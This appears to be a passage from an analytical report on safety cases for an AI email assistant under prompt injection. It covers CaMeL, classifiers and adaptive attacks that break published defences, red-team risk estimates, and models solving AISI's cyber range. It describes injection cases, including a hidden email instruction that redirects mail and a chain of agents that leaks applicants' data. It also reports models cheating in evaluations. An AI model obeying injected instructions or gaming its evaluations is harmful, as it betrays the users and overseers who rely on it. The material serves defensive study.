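1. **Planning.** The planner reads the employee's sentence and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, has the reader find an address in it, fetches the agenda, and sends the agenda to that address.
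2. **Fetching.** The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as coming from outside the company.
3. **Reading.** The reader sees the hidden instruction and may well be taken in by it. But it has no tools, and the program accepts only an email address from it. The worst it can do is return the attacker's address.
4. **Tagging.** The interpreter tags the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
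5. **Checking.** The company's policy allows the assistant to send mail to an untrusted address only with the employee's approval. The interpreter stops and asks.

No step of the program fetches the salary file, so it is safe even if the employee approves without looking, but the agenda is safe only if the policy is right and the employee notices the strange address. Willison's original scheme had the two models but no tags, so it would have protected the salary file but let the agenda go to the attacker.

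The policies are therefore an important weakness. *SPA* (2026) notes that when each tool has its own policy, the security guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete. The company would need to write rules for sending, deleting and filing, and keep them up to date. Willison also worries that people who see approval requests all day start agreeing to everything.

CaMeL also doesn't check whether an email is true, so if the employee asks for a summary, the attacker can influence what it says. Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that the summary could pass a planted instruction to the employee, who might then carry it out by hand. They also point out that the design trusts whatever the user types.

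### The cost in usefulness

A planner that never sees the email can't react to it. If the caterer asks which of two agendas the company means, an ordinary assistant can check, but CaMeL can check only if its plan already allowed for the question.

Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office that CAISI used, but they don't give the rate without CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compares completion rates with and without CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent assigned work to four others. With CaMeL protecting each agent separately, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five language models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. Most of the failures occurred because agents had to commit to a plan before seeing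 the data.

The loss does seem to shrink as models improve, but these figures may understate it for the email company. The team didn't turn on any permission policies, which would block some further actions. It also had to write descriptions of what each tool returns, because the planner can't see the results. CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because the planner has to write a whole program.

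An email assistant may lose more usefulness than average, because people often ask it to handle whatever a sender requests. *Design Patterns* accepts this loss and doubts that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. On that view, the company should decide which few jobs it needs the assistant to do with outside mail and give up the rest.

### The three guarantees compared

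| Protection | What the owner can claim | Attackers covered | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denoised smoothing | The answer stays the same for every change below a stated size | Anyone limited to small numerical changes | The owner samples enough noise, and the attack happens before the noise goes in |
| Input and output classifiers | Attacks succeeded at a measured rate | People with similar skill and time to the testers | The harm is visible in the text, and the classifiers see all of it |
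| CaMeL | Text in an email can't add steps to the plan | Outsiders who write what the assistant reads | The user is honest, and the interpreter and policies are correct |

The most important difference is that a claim about classifiers, like one about a retrained model, has to specify the number of attempts, while the claims for smoothing and CaMeL need no such limit. An attacker who knows everything about the system and tries a million times still cannot make a small change that defeats a valid certificate, or add a step to the planner's program. The certificate does have a small chance of being wrong, which the owner sets when choosing the confidence level. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) makes the same distinction between heuristic defences that detect attacks and deterministic ones that track where information goes.

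Willison concludes that detecting 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security. That is reasonable for the email assistant, where one successful attack is enough, but too harsh for weapons, where the attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation based on their most successful participant, who got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. They stress that this is an illustration, and an attacker who can retry a failed step would do better.

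The protections also guard against different attackers, so an owner may need more than one. CaMeL does not stop an employee from misusing the assistant, and Constitutional Classifiers do not stop a stranger from getting the salary file.

### Old evidence and the combined system

If the company adds a classifier that only blocks incoming messages, nearly all of its old evidence still applies. Every message the classifier lets through reaches the same model unchanged, so harmful actions on ordinary mail can't become more common, and the old bound of 1.5 in 10,000 still holds. The company would have to measure how much legitimate mail the classifier blocks. At the 0.05% rate Anthropic reported for its own traffic, the classifier would block about 10 of the 20,000 trial messages.

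Blocking the assistant's actions is riskier. Suppose the assistant moves a document by sending a copy to a colleague and then deleting the original. If a classifier blocks the first action but allows the second, the document is lost. Testing the assistant and the classifier separately would not have revealed this failure.

A denoiser changes the model's input. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6% accurate by itself but 82.8% accurate as part of the smoothed system, so an owner whose safety case relied on the first figure can no longer use that figure. Salman and colleagues make the same point about the certificate, which applies to the denoiser and classifier together, not to the classifier alone.

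CaMeL preserves the least evidence from the company's trial, in which one model read each message and acted on it. CaMeL divides this work between a model that reads messages but can't act and another that acts without reading them. The trial tested neither of those jobs. The company can still use the 20,000 messages as test material, but it has to run them through the new system, together with the requests that employees made about them.

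The protection can also have faults. One participant who attacked Anthropic's prototype seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers. A programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after each flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error. CaMeL's interpreter also has a known gap. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises the interpreter because it can leave a value tagged as trusted even when an untrusted email determined that value by affecting which branch of the program runs.

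Combining protected components can also undo the protection. Peters-Gill et al. linked three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. The first two agents treated an instruction hidden in the database as harmless data, and the second included it in its request to the third. The third agent treated that request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

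The fix was to make agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. On a fixed set of attacks, the average success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and zero with the fix, which reduced the share of maintenance tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points. The 0.2% would have looked reassuring in a test report, but an attacker who understood the gap could have targeted it every time.

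The company also has to observe staff using the protected assistant for their normal work, because a trial that only replays old messages would miss changes in how people use it. If the assistant fails at one in seven of the tasks it used to manage, some employees will look for a workaround, and the easiest is to copy the text of an email into their own request. The planner then receives any instructions an attacker put in that email as trusted, and the guarantee no longer applies.

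## Testing a retrofit against attackers who adapt, and how long the result holds

The email company can retrain its assistant, filter its mail or restrict its actions, and someone has measured an attack success rate for each option. Those rates depend heavily on how hard the testers tried. Before relying on a rate, the company should check whether the attackers knew the defence, how much effort they spent, whether they were independent of the developer, and whether the claim covers more than was tested.

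An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Security engineers normally assume that attackers have this knowledge. A test should state a limit on the testers' effort, measured in resources that a real attacker would also use, such as attempts, expert hours or computing costs. The UK AI Security Institute has found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable an AI agent appears to be, so a test with a low limit may miss attacks that a test with a higher one would find.

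Independent testing matters because a developer has a reason to stop looking for failures once the results are good. But the people who designed a defence often know best where it is weak. A sensible arrangement is for outsiders to carry out the attacks and write the conclusions, with access to the developer's design documents.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers working on image classifiers learned over several years that a defence has to be tested with attacks adapted to it. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described a problem they called "obfuscated gradients". Many attacks find failures by following the model's gradients, and a defence can make those gradients useless without removing any of the failures. The attack stops working and the defence's developers report success, but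 a slightly different attack still gets through. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke another group of published defences, again with attacks adapted to each one.

Language model researchers then made much the same mistake, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, either on fixed collections of old attacks or against general-purpose automated attacks with small budgets.

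The team used four kinds of attacker: one that followed the model's gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, a search in which a language model revised the most promising attempts, and a public competition with more than 500 participants. The team chose the attack it thought most likely to work on each defence and checked every success by hand.

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
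| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra instructions | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Extra instructions | 96% and 98%, by two methods |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
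| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Under the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the attack success rate was as low as 1% for the first two defences, and Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The Data Sentinel figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as that of a model with no defence.

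The search attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it. An owner who relied on keeping the design secret would therefore have gained little.

On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. An owner who tested those cases with the search alone would have wrongly passed nearly a third of them. The two efforts were not equal, however, since 500 people can try far more ideas than one search program.

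These results have limits. The team gave its attackers plenty of computing because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Its attack on the filters also received each filter's confidence score, which an outsider writing to the email company would not see, though someone with their own copy of the filter might. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. None of the 12 defences resembled CaMeL, which limits what a misled model can do instead of trying to keep it from being misled.

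### Evidence from 2026

The main exception so far is the model that Chen and colleagues retrained using a search for new attacks during training. Adaptive attackers rarely succeeded against it. Nasr and colleagues had predicted that something like this was possible. They argued that training on a fixed set of attacks fails, as it had for images, and that meaningful robustness has come only from training that keeps searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

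Other evidence supports the pessimistic view. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had tested more than 30 models and that all were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

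The record therefore shows that an assessor can learn very little from a low attack success rate when the defence's own developers measured it with attacks not designed for that defence. Some defences may still be useful.

### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one does not show whether the defence is sound or the attacker was not good enough.

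Suppose that 20 out of 100 proposed defences are sound, meaning they would withstand a determined attacker, and 80 are not. (If the 12 defences above had been a random sample, the failure of all 12 would rule out a share of sound defences higher than about 22%.) A weak test team breaks 30% of the unsound defences, so 56 of them pass along with the 20 sound ones, and only 26% of the defences that pass are sound. A strong team breaks 95% of the unsound defences, so only four of them pass, and 83% of the defences that pass are sound.

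The assessor therefore needs evidence about the testers' skill as well as the defence. One way to get this is to give the same team several systems with known weaknesses and count how many it breaks. If it breaks few, its failure to break the new defence is only weak evidence that the defence works.

Developers often report effort instead, such as "nobody broke this in N expert hours". If successful attacks turn up at a constant average rate per hour, the 3/n rule applies, and N hours without one give a 95% upper bound of 3/N per hour. Red-teamers spent about 3,000 hours on Anthropic's prototype classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, so the bound is one per 1,000 hours. Once a product is public, users might spend 100,000 hours trying to break it. At the upper-bound rate, they would find an average of 100 universal jailbreaks, and a single one would be enough to defeat the safeguard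 if somebody published it.

The constant rate is also doubtful, because ten people trying the same idea do not provide ten times the evidence, and a participant knows more in hour 200 than in hour one. Hours are an even less useful measure when the attacker is a program that can run in a thousand copies. A claim in hours can't guarantee a minimum time for an attack, because someone with a new idea may succeed in an afternoon.

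Effort figures are still useful for comparing two versions of a system if the same team attacks both under the same rules. They can also support a claim about deterrence when the attacker has a limited budget and gives up once it runs out. People disagree about whether a defence needs to do more than deter. Nasr and colleagues say that nobody should regard a defence as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it within a day. An owner who expects attackers to spend only a few hours may reasonably accept that defence anyway, but must then justify that expectation.

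### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* builds a complete argument on how much effort attackers need to get around safeguards. A hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that the assistant's safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. The paper considers attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

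Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to harm. A red team, people paid to attack the system, then tries to get answers to these requests. Each member's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered over time. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team measures, and combines the curves into one estimate of how long evasion takes.

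The next step turns time into risk. Let a be the number of serious attempts a year, D the damage from a success, p(t) the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend. Then:

yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards enter through p. Someone who makes r requests at a rate of Q a day needs r/Q days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, the person reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days:

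p with safeguards, at time r/Q + E(r) = p without safeguards, at time r/Q

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices make 20 attempts a year. With an unprotected assistant, a novice who makes 300 requests over 30 days has a 10% chance of success. Nobody succeeds sooner, and working longer doesn't improve the chance. If half of the novices are willing to spend 30 days, we expect one success a year. Suppose the red team then finds that evading the safeguards adds 60 days. If only 5% of novices would spend 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year. If novices would achieve 0.04 successes a year without any assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.06.

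The calculation is sensitive to the red team's figure for how long evasion takes. If evasion actually takes 20 days, and 30% of novices would spend 50 days in total, the assistant adds 0.56 successes a year, about nine times as many as with the red team's figure.

The developer keeps testing after release. Its red team searches for new jailbreaks, looks online for ones other people have found, and may buy some on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to cross the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check that a month is enough, the developer in the example simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The simulated risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to make use of the model's answers.

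### Testing the assumptions

The example includes an explicit warning that some of its assumptions are false and that a developer should make them conservative, so that any errors overstate risk. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

One assumption is that attempts are independent, but they may succeed or fail together because a published jailbreak can help every novice in the same week. An average over many simulated years can hide this, so a developer should also look at the worst simulated years.

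Another assumption is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model. Real attackers may drop the requests that trigger the safeguards and find those answers elsewhere. A red team that has to get answers to every request would then take longer than an attacker who needs only some of them, which would make the system look safer than it is.

The red team is also supposed to be more competent on average than individual novices. This is plausible for contractors hired for their skill and paid well for success. But a novice doesn't need skill to copy an expert's jailbreak, so in the example the red team collects jailbreaks from outside. It may still miss jailbreaks that a small group keeps to itself. In the simulated case, the developer has three months to notice a new jailbreak and respond to it. Responding takes one month, so the developer must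 notice the jailbreak within two.

The case also requires the model to behave in tests as it does in use. The 2025 argument rested partly on the claim that language models seemed unable to deceive their testers reliably. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating to score well is different from hiding dangerous behaviour, but it is a good reason for a developer to re-examine that claim.

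Much of the other evidence is expert judgement. The example describes its risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warns that combining conservative choices could make developers raise false alarms. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows which number a new attack changes. Without it, a developer who learned that evasion now takes 20 days instead of 60 would have no obvious way to decide whether to act.

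The method is a poor fit for the email assistant, because an attacker needs only one successful message to get the salary file. According to the example, the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough, and fast-moving threats remain an open problem.

### Safety cases tied to live data

A conventional safety case describes the system as it was when the case was signed. In 2024, researchers proposed dynamic safety cases, which stay linked to their supporting evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) builds on this work with a method that links each safety claim to live measurements and automatically produces an updated version of the case when testing or monitoring yields new results. A separate tool helps regulators or outside reviewers check the case, and a registry keeps the approved versions so that auditors can trace the changes.

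For the email company, the claim that outside messages rarely hijack the assistant might depend on a weekly attack test. If the attacks' success rate rose above an agreed limit, the system would mark the claim as unsupported and alert whoever is responsible. Kelly and McDermid's tracing method could then show which higher claims are in doubt. Computers could do much of this work, but a person would still have to decide whether the repair is adequate.

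Live measurements can also be falsely reassuring. If the number of blocked attacks falls by half, attackers may have lost interest, or they may have learned to get past the filter. Logs of ordinary mail will look normal in both cases until someone notices a loss. The weekly test is better evidence, provided the testers keep inventing attacks.

*A Structured Approach* also points out that a supplier may update its model without notice. To detect this, the company could send the assistant the same small set of messages every day and investigate when the pattern of replies changes. This would catch large changes but miss subtle ones.

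### The Zero Energy cyber range

The most important change in 2026 was in attackers' capabilities, and the company would not have seen it in live data from its own system. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for testing attackers, without human help.

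Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier AISI ranges, it has no weak path planted for models to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers worked from a threat model.

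*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

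AISI attached a long list of conditions:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with either model.
- The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
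- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The router mistake makes the result a weaker test of the intended design. But real networks contain mistakes too, and experts had not removed this one in five months of work. Zorz also reports AISI's view that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve the attackers' results.

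The older model's failure may be the most useful result for re-assurance. If the owner of a similar network had used GPT-5.6 Sol as the test attacker, every attack would have failed, and the owner could have accurately reported this. The next generation of models would then have broken into the same network, with its equipment, settings and staff unchanged. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

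Other measurements also show a large jump between these versions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so some targets are still beyond these attackers.

Safeguards will hold some attackers back. OpenAI's *path to astra* says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But safeguards protect the email company only until attackers can get equally capable models without them. In 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap applied here, attackers could have comparable open models in the first half of 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not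 predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

Criminals already use weaker tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that in November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with lower costs for attackers. The agency said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new. An old threat model may therefore still list the right attacks but underestimate how many people can carry them out.

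### When a re-assurance should expire

A credible re-assurance has the form "this version, with these connections and these tools, resisted these attackers at this level of effort". Each part can become false independently, so each needs its own expiry condition.

| Change | Part of the claim it affects | Example for the email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper attacks | The level of effort | A free program now does what took an expert a week |
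| New connection | Who can reach the system | The assistant starts reading shared calendars |
| New tool | What an attacker can gain | The assistant can now approve invoices |
| New version of the assistant's model | The system that was tested | The supplier retrains the model overnight |
| New version of the attackers' models | Their skill | A newly released model writes better attacks |

The owner decides whether to add new connections and tools, so it can require a fresh assessment before switching them on. An assessment is needed for a new tool even if the attack success rate stays the same. An attack that works 1% of the time may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a misfiled message, but not when it can make the system pay a false invoice.

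Cheaper attacks arrive from outside, and the owner has to leave a margin for them. Suppose testers spent $20,000 on attacks without success, and the threat model gives attackers $2,500. The margin is a factor of eight. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by a factor of about 2.6. Two falls of that size would reduce the margin to about 1.2, and a third would eliminate it. (This is generous to the defence, because $20,000 of failed attacks does not prove that a successful one costs more than $20,000.)

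The owner can't simply convert the margin into a date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task its tested models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first estimate implies growth of 2.8 times and the second 5.9 times. If an owner had scheduled a review for a year out based on the first estimate, the second would have moved it up to about seven months. Even the faster estimate doesn't capture sudden jumps like the one on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

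A re-assurance should therefore expire on a fixed date or when one of the events in the table occurs, whichever comes first. The date protects against changes that nobody noticed. To catch the others, somebody has to follow new model releases and published attacks, and that person needs the authority to order a retest. An easy first step is to repeat the old attack campaign with the same budget and the newest available model as the attacker. The old result has expired if this campaign succeeds where the previous one failed, but even if it fails, the owner still needs to try some new attacks.

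The company also has to decide in advance what happens when the assurance expires. Switching the assistant off may be unrealistic if 500 employees depend on it, and leaving it fully active would make the expiry date meaningless. Until the new tests are finished, the company could let it keep sorting and summarising outside mail but require an employee's approval before it sends or deletes anything.

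## Whether a safety case can be patched or must be rebuilt

The email company now knows what kind of claim it can make about a system under attack and when that claim should expire. It still has to decide whether to patch or rebuild its old safety case.

### The argument for rebuilding

The argument for rebuilding has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The benign-input assumption supports many claims at once.
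2. An attacker can make separate safeguards fail together.
3. Old evidence sets no limit on how often the system will fail under attack.
4. A local repair therefore leaves some claims without support.

There is good evidence that many claims in a safety case depend on the assumption that inputs are benign. When Netkachova, Bloomfield and Stroud revised the case for a small device in 2013 to account for attackers, they had to add something new to nearly every branch. AI safety cases probably have the same weakness. In the six-step procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose, developers justify their assumptions about the deployment setting in step three, before they analyse how any part of the system behaves. All the later steps depend on those assumptions.

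The number of claims that depend on a failed assumption matters mainly when the owner can't restore that assumption at a single point. If forty claims fail because of one assumption, a patch that makes it true again repairs all forty. The security conditions for the Boeing 757 work this way, since a barrier that keeps outsiders away from the old electronics makes the inputs benign again. This works well wherever such a barrier is possible, but the email assistant has to read outsiders' text to do its job, so each claim that depended on honest input needs its own support.

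The premise about safeguards is harder to check, because they may depend on each other in ways nobody had reason to write down. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an invented hospital that uses AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with high-risk patients. A third monitors patients on the ward, with tighter alarm limits for high-risk ones. Each system passed its own assessment. Then the first vendor recalibrates its model, and the other systems receive scores unlike those their vendors validated them on. They may perform worse although nobody has changed them.

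Schnurr's example does not include an attacker, but someone who altered a patient's record so that the first system reported a low risk would make both the anaesthetic advice less cautious and the ward alarm less sensitive.

An owner could reply that it only needs better safeguards, such as a relief valve or a fixed list of recipients, which work the same way whatever an attacker writes and so won't fail for the same reason as a misled model. But to decide where to add them, the owner has to know which existing safeguards share an input, a password or a supplier. The old case may not identify these shared dependencies, because it only had to show that each safeguard rarely fails by accident. Clymer and colleagues have developers examine each subsystem alone, then assess interactions between subsystems as a separate final step. An owner could redo that step and keep much of the rest, so this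 premise justifies rebuilding the part of the case that combines safeguards, but not necessarily the whole case.

The premise about old evidence is true of the 20,000-message trial, but it gives less reason to rebuild the safety case than it seems to. Some evidence never depended on who chose the inputs, such as the company's knowledge that employees can recover deleted messages for 30 days. Where a test result has lost its value, the owner could add an attack test under the same claim and leave the rest of the safety case unchanged.

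An attack test produces a different kind of number from the old trial, which gave a failure rate per message. If the company handles 100,000 messages a year, a rate of at most 1.5 in 10,000 means an average of at most 15 harmful actions a year, and a higher claim can use that figure. An attack test gives a result such as "an outsider who sends 500 messages has an 8% chance of success". Converting that into harmful actions per year requires knowing how many outsiders will try. Any higher claim that used the old figure, and every claim above it, must now depend on an assumed number of attackers.

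The conclusion follows if a local repair means adding a branch for outside mail and leaving everything else unchanged. It doesn't follow if the owner checks every claim, though a patch that thorough may take as much work as a rebuild. The underlying disagreement is about whether an owner who starts from the old case can find all the claims that need attention.

### The argument for patching

The argument for patching also has three premises: the owner already knows most of the hazards and their consequences, a structured safety case shows where the old assumption is used, and limits outside the model can cap the harm whatever the model does.

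The premise about hazards is convincing for an infusion pump but doubtful for an AI agent with many tools. The email company, for example, had not thought of phishing. It can fill such gaps fairly simply, without predicting what a hijacked model will do, by asking what a hostile person could do while logged in to the assistant's account. This approach follows from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, which equates the impact of prompt injection with the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The assistant has four kinds of action, so a small team could probably answer the question in an afternoon. For an agent that can run programs, the answer may be "almost anything", and its owner then can't claim to know the hazards.

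The premise about structure holds only if somebody wrote the assumption down, and often nobody did. AI systems add a further problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* observes that unexpected behaviours such as prompt injection emerge only in testing that resembles deployment. A diagram drawn before such testing will not show which claims depend on the model resisting prompt injection.

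The owner can at least estimate how many dependent claims it has missed. Two reviewers separately ask of each claim in the case, "Would this still follow if the sender wanted it to be false?" Suppose one reviewer marks 12 claims as dependent and the other marks 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If that reviewer finds about two thirds of all dependent claims, the total is about 10 ÷ ⅔ = 15. Together the reviewers found 14, so they have probably missed about one, and a patch looks reasonable.

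If only 4 claims were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 30. The reviewers would have found 18 and missed 12, so the owner should not trust a patch based on their lists. The estimate is probably too low, because a claim that is hard for one reviewer to spot is usually hard for the other too. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

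### The NCSC's view of prompt injection

The third premise, that limits outside the model can cap the harm, matters more if nobody can make the model reliable. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that models may never be reliable against prompt injection.

The argument starts from a comparison with SQL injection, a much older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison (2025) points out that this protection always works when programmers apply it correctly, and that correcting a mistake restores full protection.

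Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A model receives the developer's instructions and an outsider's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can train it to prioritize instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data, but David C describes these methods as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. He therefore considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

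This argument depends on how current models work, and it might not apply to a different kind of model. The measurements so far are consistent with it. Attack success rates on the newest models have fallen a long way, but attackers who are allowed enough attempts still succeed. An owner therefore can't rest a safety case on the unqualified claim that the model does not obey hidden instructions. At best, the owner can claim that the model rarely obeys them, and must deal with the residual risk elsewhere.

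David C also gives the usual reply to this pessimism, which is that even if a language model will always be a "confusable deputy", its owner can still use ordinary software to restrict what it can do. In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf. CaMeL is one design that restricts the model in this way. A claim about the restricting software can hold even if the model follows every hidden instruction it reads.

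The reply is sound for harms that involve a forbidden action, but it doesn't cover a permitted action with harmful content, such as a false summary. David C accepts that some risk will remain and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

The NCSC's view favours a patch that limits what the model can do, and counts against one that only adds a claim about the model's resistance to attack. It doesn't settle whether to patch the safety case or rebuild it.

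### Two revisions of the email assistant's case

Suppose the company's original case had eight claims under the top claim that the assistant is acceptably safe for handling staff mail.

In the restricted version, the mail server blocks the assistant from sending anything once the assistant has read outside text during a task. The assistant can't change this rule, but it can still file and delete messages and draft replies for an employee to send. In the autonomous version, the assistant keeps all its powers, and the company relies on a retrained model and a filter.

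| Original claim | Restricted version | Autonomous version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It sends information only to people entitled to it | Kept, with the server's rule as new support | Changed to a success rate for a stated attacker and number of attempts |
| It deletes nothing of value | Changed to "employees can recover whatever it deletes" | Changed to a success rate, which includes deletions that hide a theft |
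| An employee can stop it | Changed: the employee has 30 days to notice a deletion | Changed: the employee has to spot a disguised action before the message leaves |
| It does harm on fewer than 1.5 in 10,000 staff messages | Kept | Kept, if the retrained model passes the trial again |
| Future mail will resemble the trial's | Changed to cover staff mail only | Changed to cover staff mail only |
| Employees can recover deleted messages for 30 days | Kept, after a check that the assistant can't empty the archive | Kept, after the same check |
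| The supplier runs the version that the company tested | Kept | Changed: every new version needs new attack tests before use |
| Staff have the right training | Changed: they learn that summaries and drafts may mislead | Changed: they also learn the signs of a hijacked assistant |

The restricted version keeps four claims and changes four. It also needs three new ones:

- The server's rule follows outside text wherever it goes.
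- The assistant has no other way to get data out of the company.
- Employees read the assistant's drafts properly before they send them.

This is a patch because the tree has the same shape and the company can support most of the new claims by testing ordinary software. The rule is easiest to get wrong when outside text reaches an assistant indirectly. If an employee forwards a supplier's message to a colleague, the colleague's assistant receives it from inside the company, and a rule that checked only the sender would still let that assistant send mail. The same could happen if the assistant made a note about an outside message and read the note a week later.

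The claim about drafts is the weakest, because it depends on employees who may have forty drafts to approve in a morning. A hijacked assistant could put confidential figures in a polite reply, which an employee might then approve and send.

The company could go further by adopting a rule that David C recommends, which came from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An outsider has no right to delete an employee's mail or open the salary file, so the assistant couldn't do either while reading an outsider's message. The company could then leave its claim about deletion unchanged, and a draft could no longer contain figures from a file the assistant couldn't open.

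The autonomous version keeps two claims, changes six and needs six new ones:

- The threat model describes the attackers that the company will face.
- The testers were at least as capable as those attackers.
- The tests covered harmful combinations of actions, not only single ones.
- Monitoring will detect an attack in time to stop it.
- The results will hold until a stated expiry date.
- The company can tolerate the damage from attacks that succeed.

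The claim about monitoring has some support. David C expects that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack over several tries, so failed attempts to use a tool could give early warning. But an attacker with a private copy of the assistant can refine the attack where the company's logs won't record it.

The company would have to rebuild the case for this version. Several of the new claims belong above the old ones in the tree, because nobody can state a success rate until the threat model specifies an attacker. The new claims also determine how much evidence the company needs, which may be a great deal. Suppose tests support the claim that an outsider who sends 500 messages has at most an 8% chance of getting the salary file. If ten such outsiders try independently in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as 57%.

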